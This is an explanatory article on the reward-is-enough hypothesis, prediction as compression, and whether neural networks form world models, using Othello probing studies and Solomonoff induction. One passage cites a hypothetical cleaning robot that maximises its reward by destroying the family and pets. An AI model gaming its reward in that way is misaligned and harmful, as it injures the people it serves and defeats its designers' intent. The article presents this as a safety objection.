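# Can general intelligence arise from maximising a single number, and do trained networks form models of the world?

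## What scalar objectives and world models are

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, to raise or lower a single number called the scalar objective. This objective may be a reward, which training raises, or an error, also called a loss, which training lowers. Researchers disagree about whether optimising a single number can produce general intelligence, including abilities that nobody designed into the system. They also disagree about whether the resulting networks contain models of the world that produced their data, or only a large collection of correlations.

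Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames in the board game Go as separate problems, each with its own objective. DeepMind's program AlphaZero instead maximised a single number, a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. It still learned to play well in every phase, as Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward is enough*.

The standard case for the second question is a network trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, only to predict the next move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Yet the researchers could work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When they altered that activity to match a slightly different board, the predicted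 moves tended to change to fit it.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The terms used to describe AlphaZero come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. An agent is a system that receives an observation at each time step and outputs an action. In chess, the observation is the position and the action is a move. The environment is everything outside the part of the system that chooses actions, so a robot's arms and cameras belong to its environment. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment.

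An agent that chased the next reward alone would often do badly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom pays a little at every step. Climbing pays nothing, but the slide down on the following step pays more than two rests put together, and a short-sighted agent never finds this worth doing. The quantity that reinforcement learning maximises is therefore the return, the sum of rewards over time. Many designs shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

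return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. The value of γ therefore determines how far ahead the agent has reason to plan.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. Reward training changes the policy to increase the expected return. The definition doesn't specify how a policy works internally, so it can be a lookup table, a network, or a program that searches through possible futures.

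### Losses and next-token prediction

A loss measures how far a network's output is from a target. For sequences the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the item that came next. The Othello network chooses among 60 squares, so if it spread its probability evenly, its loss on each move would be log 60, or about 4.1. If it gave half its probability to the move that the players made, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.7. Training averages this loss over many positions and applies gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each parameter would lower the average and then makes that change. In a language model the items are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, so the task is called next-token prediction. Where several continuations are possible, the average loss cannot fall to zero, and it is lowest when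 the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Reward training and prediction training both optimise one number. Whether they maximise or minimise it doesn't matter, because maximising a return is the same as minimising its negative. The two differ in their data and feedback. A predictor trains on existing sequences, and its guesses don't change them, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. The predictor is also shown the right answer after every guess, whereas the agent learns only how well its actions turned out. It therefore has to try new actions to find out whether they would work better.

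Real systems mix the two. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero's network by minimising a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − q · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of a game, v is the network's forecast of that result, p is the network's move probabilities, and q is the improved move probabilities from a search through possible continuations. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The formula trains the network to predict z and q, but AlphaZero counts as a reward-trained system because both come from games the program played against itself, so each improvement in play changed the data for the next round. Large language models also combine prediction with reward. Zhu describes next-token prediction on internet-scale text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Evidence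 about a finished language model therefore may not show what prediction alone can produce.

### General intelligence

"General intelligence" here means the ability to achieve many different goals in many different circumstances, an informal definition that Legg and Hutter distilled from a collection of definitions by psychologists. Their formal measure adds up an agent's expected return over all computable environments with bounded total reward, halving an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest description. By this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had hardly any general intelligence, since it could only play chess. AlphaZero's learning method was more general, but its trained networks were not, because Silver, Hubert and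 colleagues trained a separate instance for each game.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including scores on IQ tests, efficiency in learning, the optimisation of rewards and the ability to predict, and finds that none is widely accepted. Defining intelligence as optimising reward, or as predicting well, largely answers the first question by definition. Legg and Hutter's measure has this problem to some extent, because it expresses every goal as a reward. But it leaves open the more interesting question of whether training on one objective in one setting produces competence at goals that were not part of the training.

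### Four claims that share the name "world model"

The idea of an inner model is older than AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to two psychologists. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality, in which they can try out actions before taking them. Edward Tolman reported in 1948 that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which a memory of past routes would not explain. The term "world model" is now used much more loosely. Zhu finds it applied to predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and even policies. This causes part of the dispute about whether networks have world models, because people test different claims and report the results under one name. Four of these claims recur, each stronger than the one before.

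The weakest is that the state of the world can be read from the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this a precise form, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. A camera image goes in, motor commands come out, and between them lies the network's internal activity. Suppose that a simple function g, applied to that activity, yields the robot's position on a floor plan. Then the network contains a world model in their sense, namely the floor plan with the robot marked on it. In symbols,

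g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

where w is the full state of the room, α turns it into a camera image, f turns the image into internal activity, and φ(w) is the simplified state. Such a model is a state representation: it tells how things stand now.

The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could work out the answer itself and would reveal little about the network. Even with a simple g, the result can be trivial. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of parts of geography, so finding geography inside a network that reads text may reflect the text more than the network's processing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. They call it "emergent" only if no such function could read it from the output, since a network whose task is to report the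 mood of a text will obviously represent mood.

In practice, researchers find g by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. They train it on activity recorded from many inputs whose true state they know, then test it on new inputs. As a control, they can train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, whose activity still carries some information about the input. If the probe is more accurate on the trained network, that suggests training built the representation.

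The next claim is that the network uses the information a probe finds, which a successful probe alone does not show. To test this, researchers change the network's internal activity so that the probe's output matches a different state, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the result suits the altered state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Holding that neuron at zero made the network generate negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive. Later work has raised doubts about how much the neuron matters to prediction.

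A network can use a represented state to varying degrees. The review neuron influenced the tone of the text but did not determine the next character. Similarly, a network can rely on a represented state for part of its output and on heuristics for the rest. A heuristic is a local rule that gives right answers in some cases without representing the whole state. A more demanding claim is therefore that the network is coherent, meaning that it treats histories alike if they lead to the same state and differently if they don't. In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A network could pass probing and intervention tests on ordinary games and still not be coherent, for instance if it predicts well after a common order of moves but badly after a rare order that reaches the same position.

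Researchers can test coherence from a system's outputs alone, but those outputs do not establish how the system produces them. A table listing every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board would give perfectly coherent answers, yet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg decline to call it a model of the game. No such table could cover Othello, which has far too many possible games. Coherent behaviour is therefore better evidence of a world model in a large domain than in a small one, and better still when researchers have also located a representation inside the system.

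The strongest of the four claims concerns the effects of actions. A floor plan shows where the door is and leaves out what will happen if the robot pushes it. For that the network needs a transition model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as an estimate of

P(next state = s′ | present state = s, action = a)

for all states and actions, with an error no larger than some stated bound. With such an estimate an agent can plan, since it can run through a series of actions on the model before taking any of them. Richens and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for this and expressly exclude representations of the state alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do the opposite and leave the effects of actions to later work. Two groups could thus examine the same network, one reporting a world model and the other none, without contradicting each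 other. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also grades world-model claims by strength, and it keeps the grade apart from the choices that engineers made in building the model.

The terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent is designed and leave open what forms inside its network during training. A model-based agent has a component for predicting the environment, which engineers either write themselves or train for the purpose. AlphaZero is model-based because its programmers supplied the rules of each game, which its search used to play out possible continuations. It had to learn which positions were good and which moves were worth considering, but not what a move does to the board, so its success cannot show that reward training produces a transition model. A model-free agent is built without such a component and adjusts its policy directly from experience,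 but its network may still develop a state representation, or even a transition model.

### How the two questions connect

If a network formed a world model without being specifically trained to, maximising a single number would have produced a piece of cognition as a by-product. Experiments on small networks are therefore relevant to whether general intelligence can arise in the same way, but a world model does not imply general intelligence. The Othello network may represent the board very well, yet it can only continue games of Othello.

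Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence is possible without a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a continuous loop of perception and action without explicit internal representations. Richens and colleagues, who report his view, argue instead that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a transition model of its environment, whether or not it was designed to.

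## The view that maximising reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, published *Reward is enough* in volume 299 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis: "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent has abilities such as perception, memory and language because they help it earn reward, and these abilities need no objectives of their own.

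"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich environment will become generally intelligent in practice. Someone could accept the paper's hypothesis about what successful behaviour involves but reject this conjecture about what learning will achieve, for example because the learning would take impractically long.

### From one reward to many abilities

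The argument for the hypothesis runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex environment, such as the natural world, an agent needs many abilities to succeed.
2. Reward measures success, so any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must include those abilities.
3. A single reward can therefore be enough to produce all of them, without a separate objective for each.

Inferring an agent's abilities from its success is close to a matter of logic. Let V* be the highest return that any policy could earn, and let W be the highest return possible without some ability, such as memory. If W is below V*, every policy that earns V* has that ability. Suppose that the best possible squirrel finds 100 nuts in a season, and the best squirrel without a memory finds 80. Any squirrel that finds more than 80 must have a memory, but one that finds 75 may or may not. Real agents rarely reach the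 maximum, so we can infer only those abilities whose absence would lower the highest possible return by more than the agent falls short of V*.

Silver and colleagues use the squirrel as an example, though without these numbers. They treat its brain as a system that receives sensations and sends out motor commands, and they suppose that its reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff about them so that other animals don't steal the nuts. None of these skills is part of the reward. The squirrel needs them because nuts differ in size and shape and lie on leaves, branches or soil, the weather changes, and its own body ages. If the reward were survival time, freedom from pain or number of offspring instead, the squirrel would still need to see, move and handle objects.

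"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward matters little, since even a reward that sounds almost pointless could require much of what people mean by intelligence. It gives the example of an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, the agent may need to classify pebbles, find its way to pebble beaches and understand how tides move the stones. To do it better still, it may need to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent machinery, or build a corporation that collects them.

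The early items on this list yield pebbles quickly, whereas a corporation yields them only after a long series of steps that bring in none. The best possible pebble collector would take those steps if they raised its total. An agent that learns by trial and error might stay at one good beach, because no small change in its behaviour there would bring in more. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can keep improving its return, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. Most of the disagreement is about whether real agents can keep improving.

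"Reward is Enough" also argues that reward explains some things that specialised objectives miss. When a classifier is trained on labelled images, mistaking a crocodile for a log typically counts as one error among many. For an animal, the danger of that mistake depends on whether it is walking or swimming. Similarly, game theorists often describe good social behaviour as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An agent that maximises its own reward can do better than its equilibrium strategy by exploiting others' mistakes. A single reward also determines how an agent's abilities should work together, since each matters only for what it adds to the total. The paper's main working example of this is AlphaZero, although it accepts that such successes come in settings far narrower than those animals face.

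### General intelligence from one environment

Legg and Hutter measure general intelligence across a vast range of separate environments. Silver and colleagues propose that one reward in one complex environment can be enough to produce it. An animal has a single continuous stream of experience, in which it must pursue subgoals such as foraging, fighting and fleeing to satisfy its hunger or reproduce. An artificial agent rewarded only for battery life or survival might face an equally wide range of subgoals, and would then need a general ability to achieve them.

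"Reward is enough" treats generalisation the same way. Researchers usually test it by moving a system from one labelled task to another, say from photographs to paintings. A fruit-eating animal gets no such labels. It may meet a new tree every day, suffer an injury or live through a drought, and each time it has to apply what it learned in past states to a new one.

On this argument, an agent becomes only as general as the subgoals its environment rewards. A robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged might learn to bargain for electricity but still be unable to prove a theorem, if proving theorems never helped it recharge. General intelligence, in the sense of achieving many different goals, also requires skills learned for one set of subgoals to carry over to goals that never served the reward. Humans are an encouraging case, since people do mathematics that did nothing for their ancestors'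 survival. Silver and colleagues give examples of this kind of breadth but don't prove that it must arise.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of sample efficiency, or how much experience an agent would need. They accept that learning can fail altogether in some artificial environments. They also don't explain how to build the agent. They define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising return, perhaps with "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

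Sutton explained this omission in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson thought the article should have explained how agents form internal models. Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He was "totally on board with models" and described what is called a transition model, which takes a state and a way of behaving and returns the resulting state. Sutton expects the pursuit of reward to drive an agent to form such a model, so finding one inside an agent would not count against his view.

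The reward-is-enough hypothesis also differs from the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as the maximisation of a summed scalar reward. Sutton believes both, but someone who thinks that some human goals cannot be expressed as a single number could still expect a pebble-collecting agent to become intelligent. Someone could also accept only the reward hypothesis, because a reward might express a goal perfectly and still be useless for teaching an agent to reach it.

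Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, which animals get from evolution and machines get from their designers. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer, because what an agent might need to know quickly exceeds what it could store in advance.

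### Why they think prediction and imitation fall short

Silver and colleagues consider several alternatives to reward, including prediction. They object that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't determine what it should do. A perfect weather forecast doesn't settle whether to take an umbrella, because that also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. The objection is correct for prediction alone, but it is weaker when the data record what people did, because a network that predicts a person's next action can act by carrying out its prediction.

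"Reward is enough" argues that a system trained to copy humans may be confined to behaviours that humans already show, and that it has no way to optimise for non-human goals in non-human environments. The paper makes a similar point about offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience. A huge collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show anyone building a nut harvester. An agent could generalise beyond the recordings, but imperfectly, and the experience it most needs may be almost absent from them. An agent that acts for itself can try something it is unsure about, see what happens and fill the gap in its knowledge.

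"Reward is enough" applies this reasoning to language as well. It acknowledges that training on a single predictive objective has helped researchers make progress on many language problems often treated separately, but argues that any body of text is unlikely to cover what people do with language when something unforeseen happens, such as finding words that will help control a new disease. Speakers also use language to get results. A salesperson learns which phrases sell, but a corpus doesn't show a learner how its own words would have worked on a particular customer.

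Silver and colleagues argue that learning from a fixed record has a limit, but they don't estimate where it lies, and the range of behaviours that someone could assemble from human data may be very large. Their case is also weaker against systems that first learn to predict and then learn from reward, since these systems receive feedback on their own actions.

### The charge that the hypothesis is empty

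Herbert Roitblat's main objection to the article, made in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, is that its reasoning is circular. Silver and his co-authors define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

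Sutton comes close to granting that the argument is circular. In the AIhub conversation he says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the definition doesn't imply that an animal needs memory and the ability to bluff to stay fed. That claim depends on facts about the animal's environment, such as its food supply, the winters and the risk of theft, and it could be false. So the circularity affects the use of the word "intelligence" but doesn't undermine the claims about particular abilities.

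Roitblat also takes up the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 objection to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner assumes that the person was previously rewarded for saying this in response to some feature of the painting. He could have given the same explanation if the person had said "crooked" or suggested lunch, so it doesn't predict which remark the person will make.

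Every behaviour maximises some reward, so saying only that intelligent behaviour does so doesn't distinguish it from any other behaviour. For any policy π, however foolish, we can define a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what π would do and 0 otherwise, and π then maximises the return.

Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that a designer can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it, for instance by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies correctly. Their own claim is much stronger. They argue that abilities will arise from any one of many ordinary rewards that are not defined in terms of those abilities. The pebble reward, for example, is fixed before anyone observes the agent's behaviour and has nothing to do with language or engineering. If agents trained on it in a rich world never learned to use tools, that would be evidence against the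 view. The distinction between the two claims therefore answers Chomsky's objection for artificial agents.

Explaining abilities by the reward they serve works less well for animals. Nobody set the squirrel's reward, so researchers have to infer from how squirrels live whether it is satiation, survival or something else. Some abilities may also be by-products that served no reward when they arose. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who made this point in 1979 with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular surfaces between its arches. The spandrels are richly decorated, but they would be there even if nobody wanted to decorate them, because the building rests on arches.

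As worded, the hypothesis would also be hard to refute with artificial agents. If a trained agent turns out to be unintelligent, a defender can say that the environment was not rich enough or the agent not powerful enough, and Silver and colleagues give no measure of either. Their view does suggest comparisons that could count against it. Richer environments should produce more abilities when the reward is held fixed, and quite different rewards should produce similar abilities in the same environment.

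### How much the environment and the algorithm contribute

If hunger, survival and pebbles all lead to much the same abilities, the choice among them can't explain why an agent has those abilities and not others. Most of the explanation must come from the environment. A pebble-collecting agent in a bare room, with a machine that drops a pebble whenever it presses a button, will learn only to press the button. The agent still needs some objective in order to improve, so reward can be "enough" only in the sense that training needs no other objective. Silver and colleagues agree that which abilities emerge, and how fast, depends on the environment and on the learning algorithm, including its inductive biases (built-in tendencies that make some solutions easier to learn than others).

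A complex environment may also require fewer abilities than it seems to. Another example in *Reward is enough* is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would supposedly have to follow conversations to predict mess and persuade young children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer has to add constraints to prevent this, and the designer's intelligence then becomes part of the explanation for the robot's.

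This objection is mainly about safety, and a robot capable of such destruction might be very intelligent. But it also weakens the claim that the environment requires all the listed abilities, because a robot that removes the children has no need to persuade them. An agent needs an ability only if there is no easier way to get the reward. Many shortcuts are impossible in nature. A squirrel, for example, can't prevent winter. In an artificial environment, the designers have to find the shortcuts and close them.

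Roitblat argues that reward only selects among behaviours that something else has produced. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. In the TechTalks essay, he points out that AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, the search method and a representation of the board, and also had it practise by playing against itself. He sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly.

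AlphaZero is therefore weaker evidence that reward alone is enough than it first appears. But a program that chooses one legal move at a time can assemble a plan that no programmer wrote, so Roitblat goes too far in saying that reward can't produce anything new, since the actions must already exist. He also criticises the 2021 article for assuming a blank slate, but the phrase he quotes comes from an earlier paper on AlphaZero, and the article allows for innate knowledge.

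The algorithm matters most when rewards are rare. In chess the reward is zero on every move until the game ends, which seems to give the agent very little to learn from. Sutton's answer, in the AIhub conversation, is the value function, a learned forecast of the return from the present position. After each move the agent can calculate the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is the forecast before the move, V(s′) is the forecast after it, and γ is the discount factor. If the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and γ is 1, δ is 0.2, even though no reward has arrived. The agent can then strengthen the choice that led to the improvement. One number at the end of the game thus becomes feedback on every move, but only because someone designed an algorithm that makes and corrects forecasts.

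Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution for reproductive success explains the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward explains much of how that brain develops into an adult's. Human intelligence is therefore evidence of what reward can produce over an entire evolutionary history, but it doesn't show that an agent starting with little built in could achieve the same within one training run.

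### Silver and Sutton since 2021

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, which would eventually far outweigh the human data used to train current systems. They also described the agent in more detail than they had in 2021. It would use internal simulations to predict the consequences of its actions, so it would need a transition model, and it would keep adapting for months or years after release.

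Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that large language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must constantly update its approximations. The hypothesis extends the 2021 argument that an agent can't store in advance everything it may need to know. It is also a problem for anyone hoping to train agents mostly in simulation, where experience is easy to generate.

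A known obstacle to such lifelong learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm that he and Javed favour. If he is wrong, an agent with the right reward and a rich environment could still fail to accumulate abilities.

Silver left DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to create superintelligence. He thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. Some DeepMind researchers, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still think language models can achieve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

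Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, also invested, citing the aim of agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. This funding shows confidence in Silver's record, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

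The company's hiring also suggests that Silver expects the hard part to be finding the learning algorithm, which the 2021 article left open. Junhyuk Oh, who joined by September 2026 to run reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that Ineffable will automate part of that search.

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, one of the firms that led the investment, describe the planned system as a "superlearner". They say it is meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. Such a system would test the 2021 conjecture more directly than a language model can, because nobody could credit its abilities to prior training on human text, although the people who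 design its environment might still deserve some of the credit.

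## The view that predicting data is enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of this view in 2023. In a conversation that Miessler quotes in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, he called text "a projection of the world". He said that a network that compresses the correlations in text very well learns some representation of the process that produced the text, including people's hopes, motives and situations. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

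In the same interview, Sutskever said that artificial general intelligence would quite likely take a somewhat different form, combining next-token prediction with older ideas. He therefore did not claim that prediction alone is enough.

### From the record to the process behind it

A large body of text contains sums, laboratory reports, bug fixes, court judgments and quarrels. If the text so far ends in "347 × 912 =", word frequencies help very little in predicting the digits that follow, and a network that can multiply will have a lower loss than one that can't. If the text is a letter from someone who has just been insulted, it helps to have some way of working out how insulted people behave. On this argument, both abilities come from minimising one number, even though nobody specified them in the loss, much as the squirrel's memory came from seeking food.

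The abilities needed to predict data well depend on the data, just as the abilities needed to maximise reward depended on the environment in the argument about reward. There is nothing to learn from a list of random digits, but predicting a varied record of what people know and do could require many abilities.

Prediction also has a considerable advantage over reward as a route to general intelligence, because knowledge of how the world behaves isn't tied to one goal. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that an agent trained only on the reward for one task has to learn its policy again when the task changes, whereas an agent with a transition model could reuse that model for any new goal.

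### Prediction measured in bits

Information theory makes "predicting well" precise by turning it into the size of a file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, give the cross-entropy loss as

H(p, p̂) = E[ −Σᵢ log₂ p̂(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the process that produced the sequence, p̂ gives the network's probabilities, and E is the average over sequences from p. This is the usual loss for next-token prediction, added up over the sequence. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the answer in bits.

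The formula also gives the length of a file compressed by arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each item in the sequence, it keeps a slice of the current interval, with a width proportional to the probability the network gave that item. A sequence with a total probability of 1/1024 ends in a slice 1/1024 wide, and specifying a number inside that slice takes about ten binary digits. Anyone with the same network can reverse the steps and recover the sequence exactly. Items to which the network gave a high probability barely narrow the slice, so they add little to the file. Training a language model to predict is therefore the same task as training it to compress.

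A network can predict Othello moves better by tracking the board. Suppose the players choose at random among the legal moves, and 8 moves are legal in some position. A predictor that tracks the board correctly gives each of them a probability of 1/8, so its loss is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the lowest possible on average. A predictor that gives equal probability to 60 squares has a loss of log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits.

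A predictor can improve on guessing by ruling out occupied squares. After 20 moves, 24 of the 64 squares hold discs, counting the four on the board at the start. That leaves 40 squares and a loss of log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Reducing the loss to 3 bits requires identifying which moves are legal. That depends on the colours of the discs, since a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The list of moves doesn't give the colours, so the network would have to infer them. Most of the possible reduction in loss therefore comes from something close to tracking the board, although the network isn't explicitly trained to do that. Whether trained networks reduce their loss this way is an empirical question, which researchers have tested on networks trained on board games.

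### Why compressing one thing might help with another

Sutskever asked in an August 2023 talk why optimising one objective, such as predicting text, should help with a different one that engineers care about, such as answering questions. The talk is transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*.

His answer imagines two files, X and Y, and a very good compressor. If the files have patterns in common, the compressor can use what it finds in X to shorten Y. Writing C for compressed size,

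shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

If the files shrink to 20 and 10 megabytes separately but to 26 together, they share 4 megabytes of structure. If X is a large body of text and Y is a task that someone cares about, the formula gives how much X can help with Y. Sutskever allowed that the unlabelled data, X, could be useless for the task, so his account explains how broad abilities could arise from prediction but does not show that they will.

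Delétang and colleagues provide some evidence that such transfer happens. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress small grey patches of photographs and recordings of speech. It reduced the patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the patches. Chinchilla had evidently learned to pick up patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data. But noticing that neighbouring pixels have similar brightness requires far less than general intelligence.

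These percentages also leave out the network itself, which the recipient needs to decompress the file. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. At two bytes per parameter, however, the network is 14 gigabytes, so the network and compressed file together are over 14 times as large as the original. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also accepts that a strict count includes the parameters. Including them matters because a decompressor that contained a copy of the file could "compress" it to almost nothing without understanding anything. Testing on new kinds of data, as with Chinchilla's images, is another way to rule out a stored copy.

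In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched a contest to compress the same Wikipedia extract. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places the contest in a line of work that includes a 1999 proposal to test intelligence by text compression. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is about 110 megabytes, or just under 0.9 bits per character. Gwern, in *Hutter Prize*, calls the theory behind the contest impeccable but thinks the contest tests the wrong conditions. Entrants get roughly one processor core and less than 10 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the large networks that have made the link between prediction and intelligence interesting.

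Hutter thinks intelligence involves utility maximisation as well as compression. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* names these as the two key concepts and treats the other aspects of intelligence as emergent. AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, combines a predictor with reinforcement learning.

### When a cheaper rule predicts as well

Some data can be predicted just as well without a correct model of its source, so low loss does not always show that a network has learned one. If every game in a collection follows one of forty memorised lines, a list of those lines predicts the moves as well as a model of the board does. A harder case is a long record of barometer readings and weather. A falling needle precedes storms, and the record fits equally well whether the needle causes storms or low pressure causes both. The two explanations lead to different predictions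 only if someone pushes the needle down by hand, so they have exactly the same loss if nobody in the record does so.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make this objection to language models in general. Many states of the world can lead to the same words, so the state can't be determined from the text alone, and more text may not help. They accept that language models represent some facts about objects and space, but argue that the prediction objective doesn't force these representations to be causally consistent.

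This argument is right about the objective, but it probably underestimates the data. People write about experiments, repairs and mistakes, so text is full of reports of people intervening in the world. Alaswad and colleagues also concede that a model built explicitly to represent states can learn spurious correlations if it only observes. They report that agents with direct access to the state of a new game won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for language models. But those agents had also trained on the game, so the prediction objective alone can't explain the gap.

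Even when a model of the true process predicts the data better than heuristics do, it may be only slightly better. A set of heuristics that finds the right 8 Othello moves in 99 positions out of 100, and guesses among 60 squares in the other, would have an average loss only about 0.03 bits above the best possible. As the heuristics improve, replacing them with a model of the board reduces the loss by less and less.

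The network must also be able to do the calculation that the true process requires. The small networks that Delétang and colleagues trained took in 2,048 bytes at a time, and no amount of training lets a network use input outside its window. A network can also do only a limited amount of calculation per token. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that language models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they couldn't write out the steps, but quite good when they could.

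Finally, training has to find the solution, and gradient descent may never reach a good one from the network's starting point, even if one exists. In his talk, Sutskever compared training to a search through small programs and called its success a "miracle". Training does succeed, but that doesn't guarantee which program the search will find.

### Solomonoff induction, the ideal case

For one predictor, part of the argument is a theorem. Ray Solomonoff described it in 1964. It combines the forecasts of every predictor q that a computer could run, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in the length ℓ(q) of its program:

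S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that q gives to the whole sequence x. Since every predictor is in the sum, S(x) can't be smaller than any single term. Taking logarithms gives the guarantee:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

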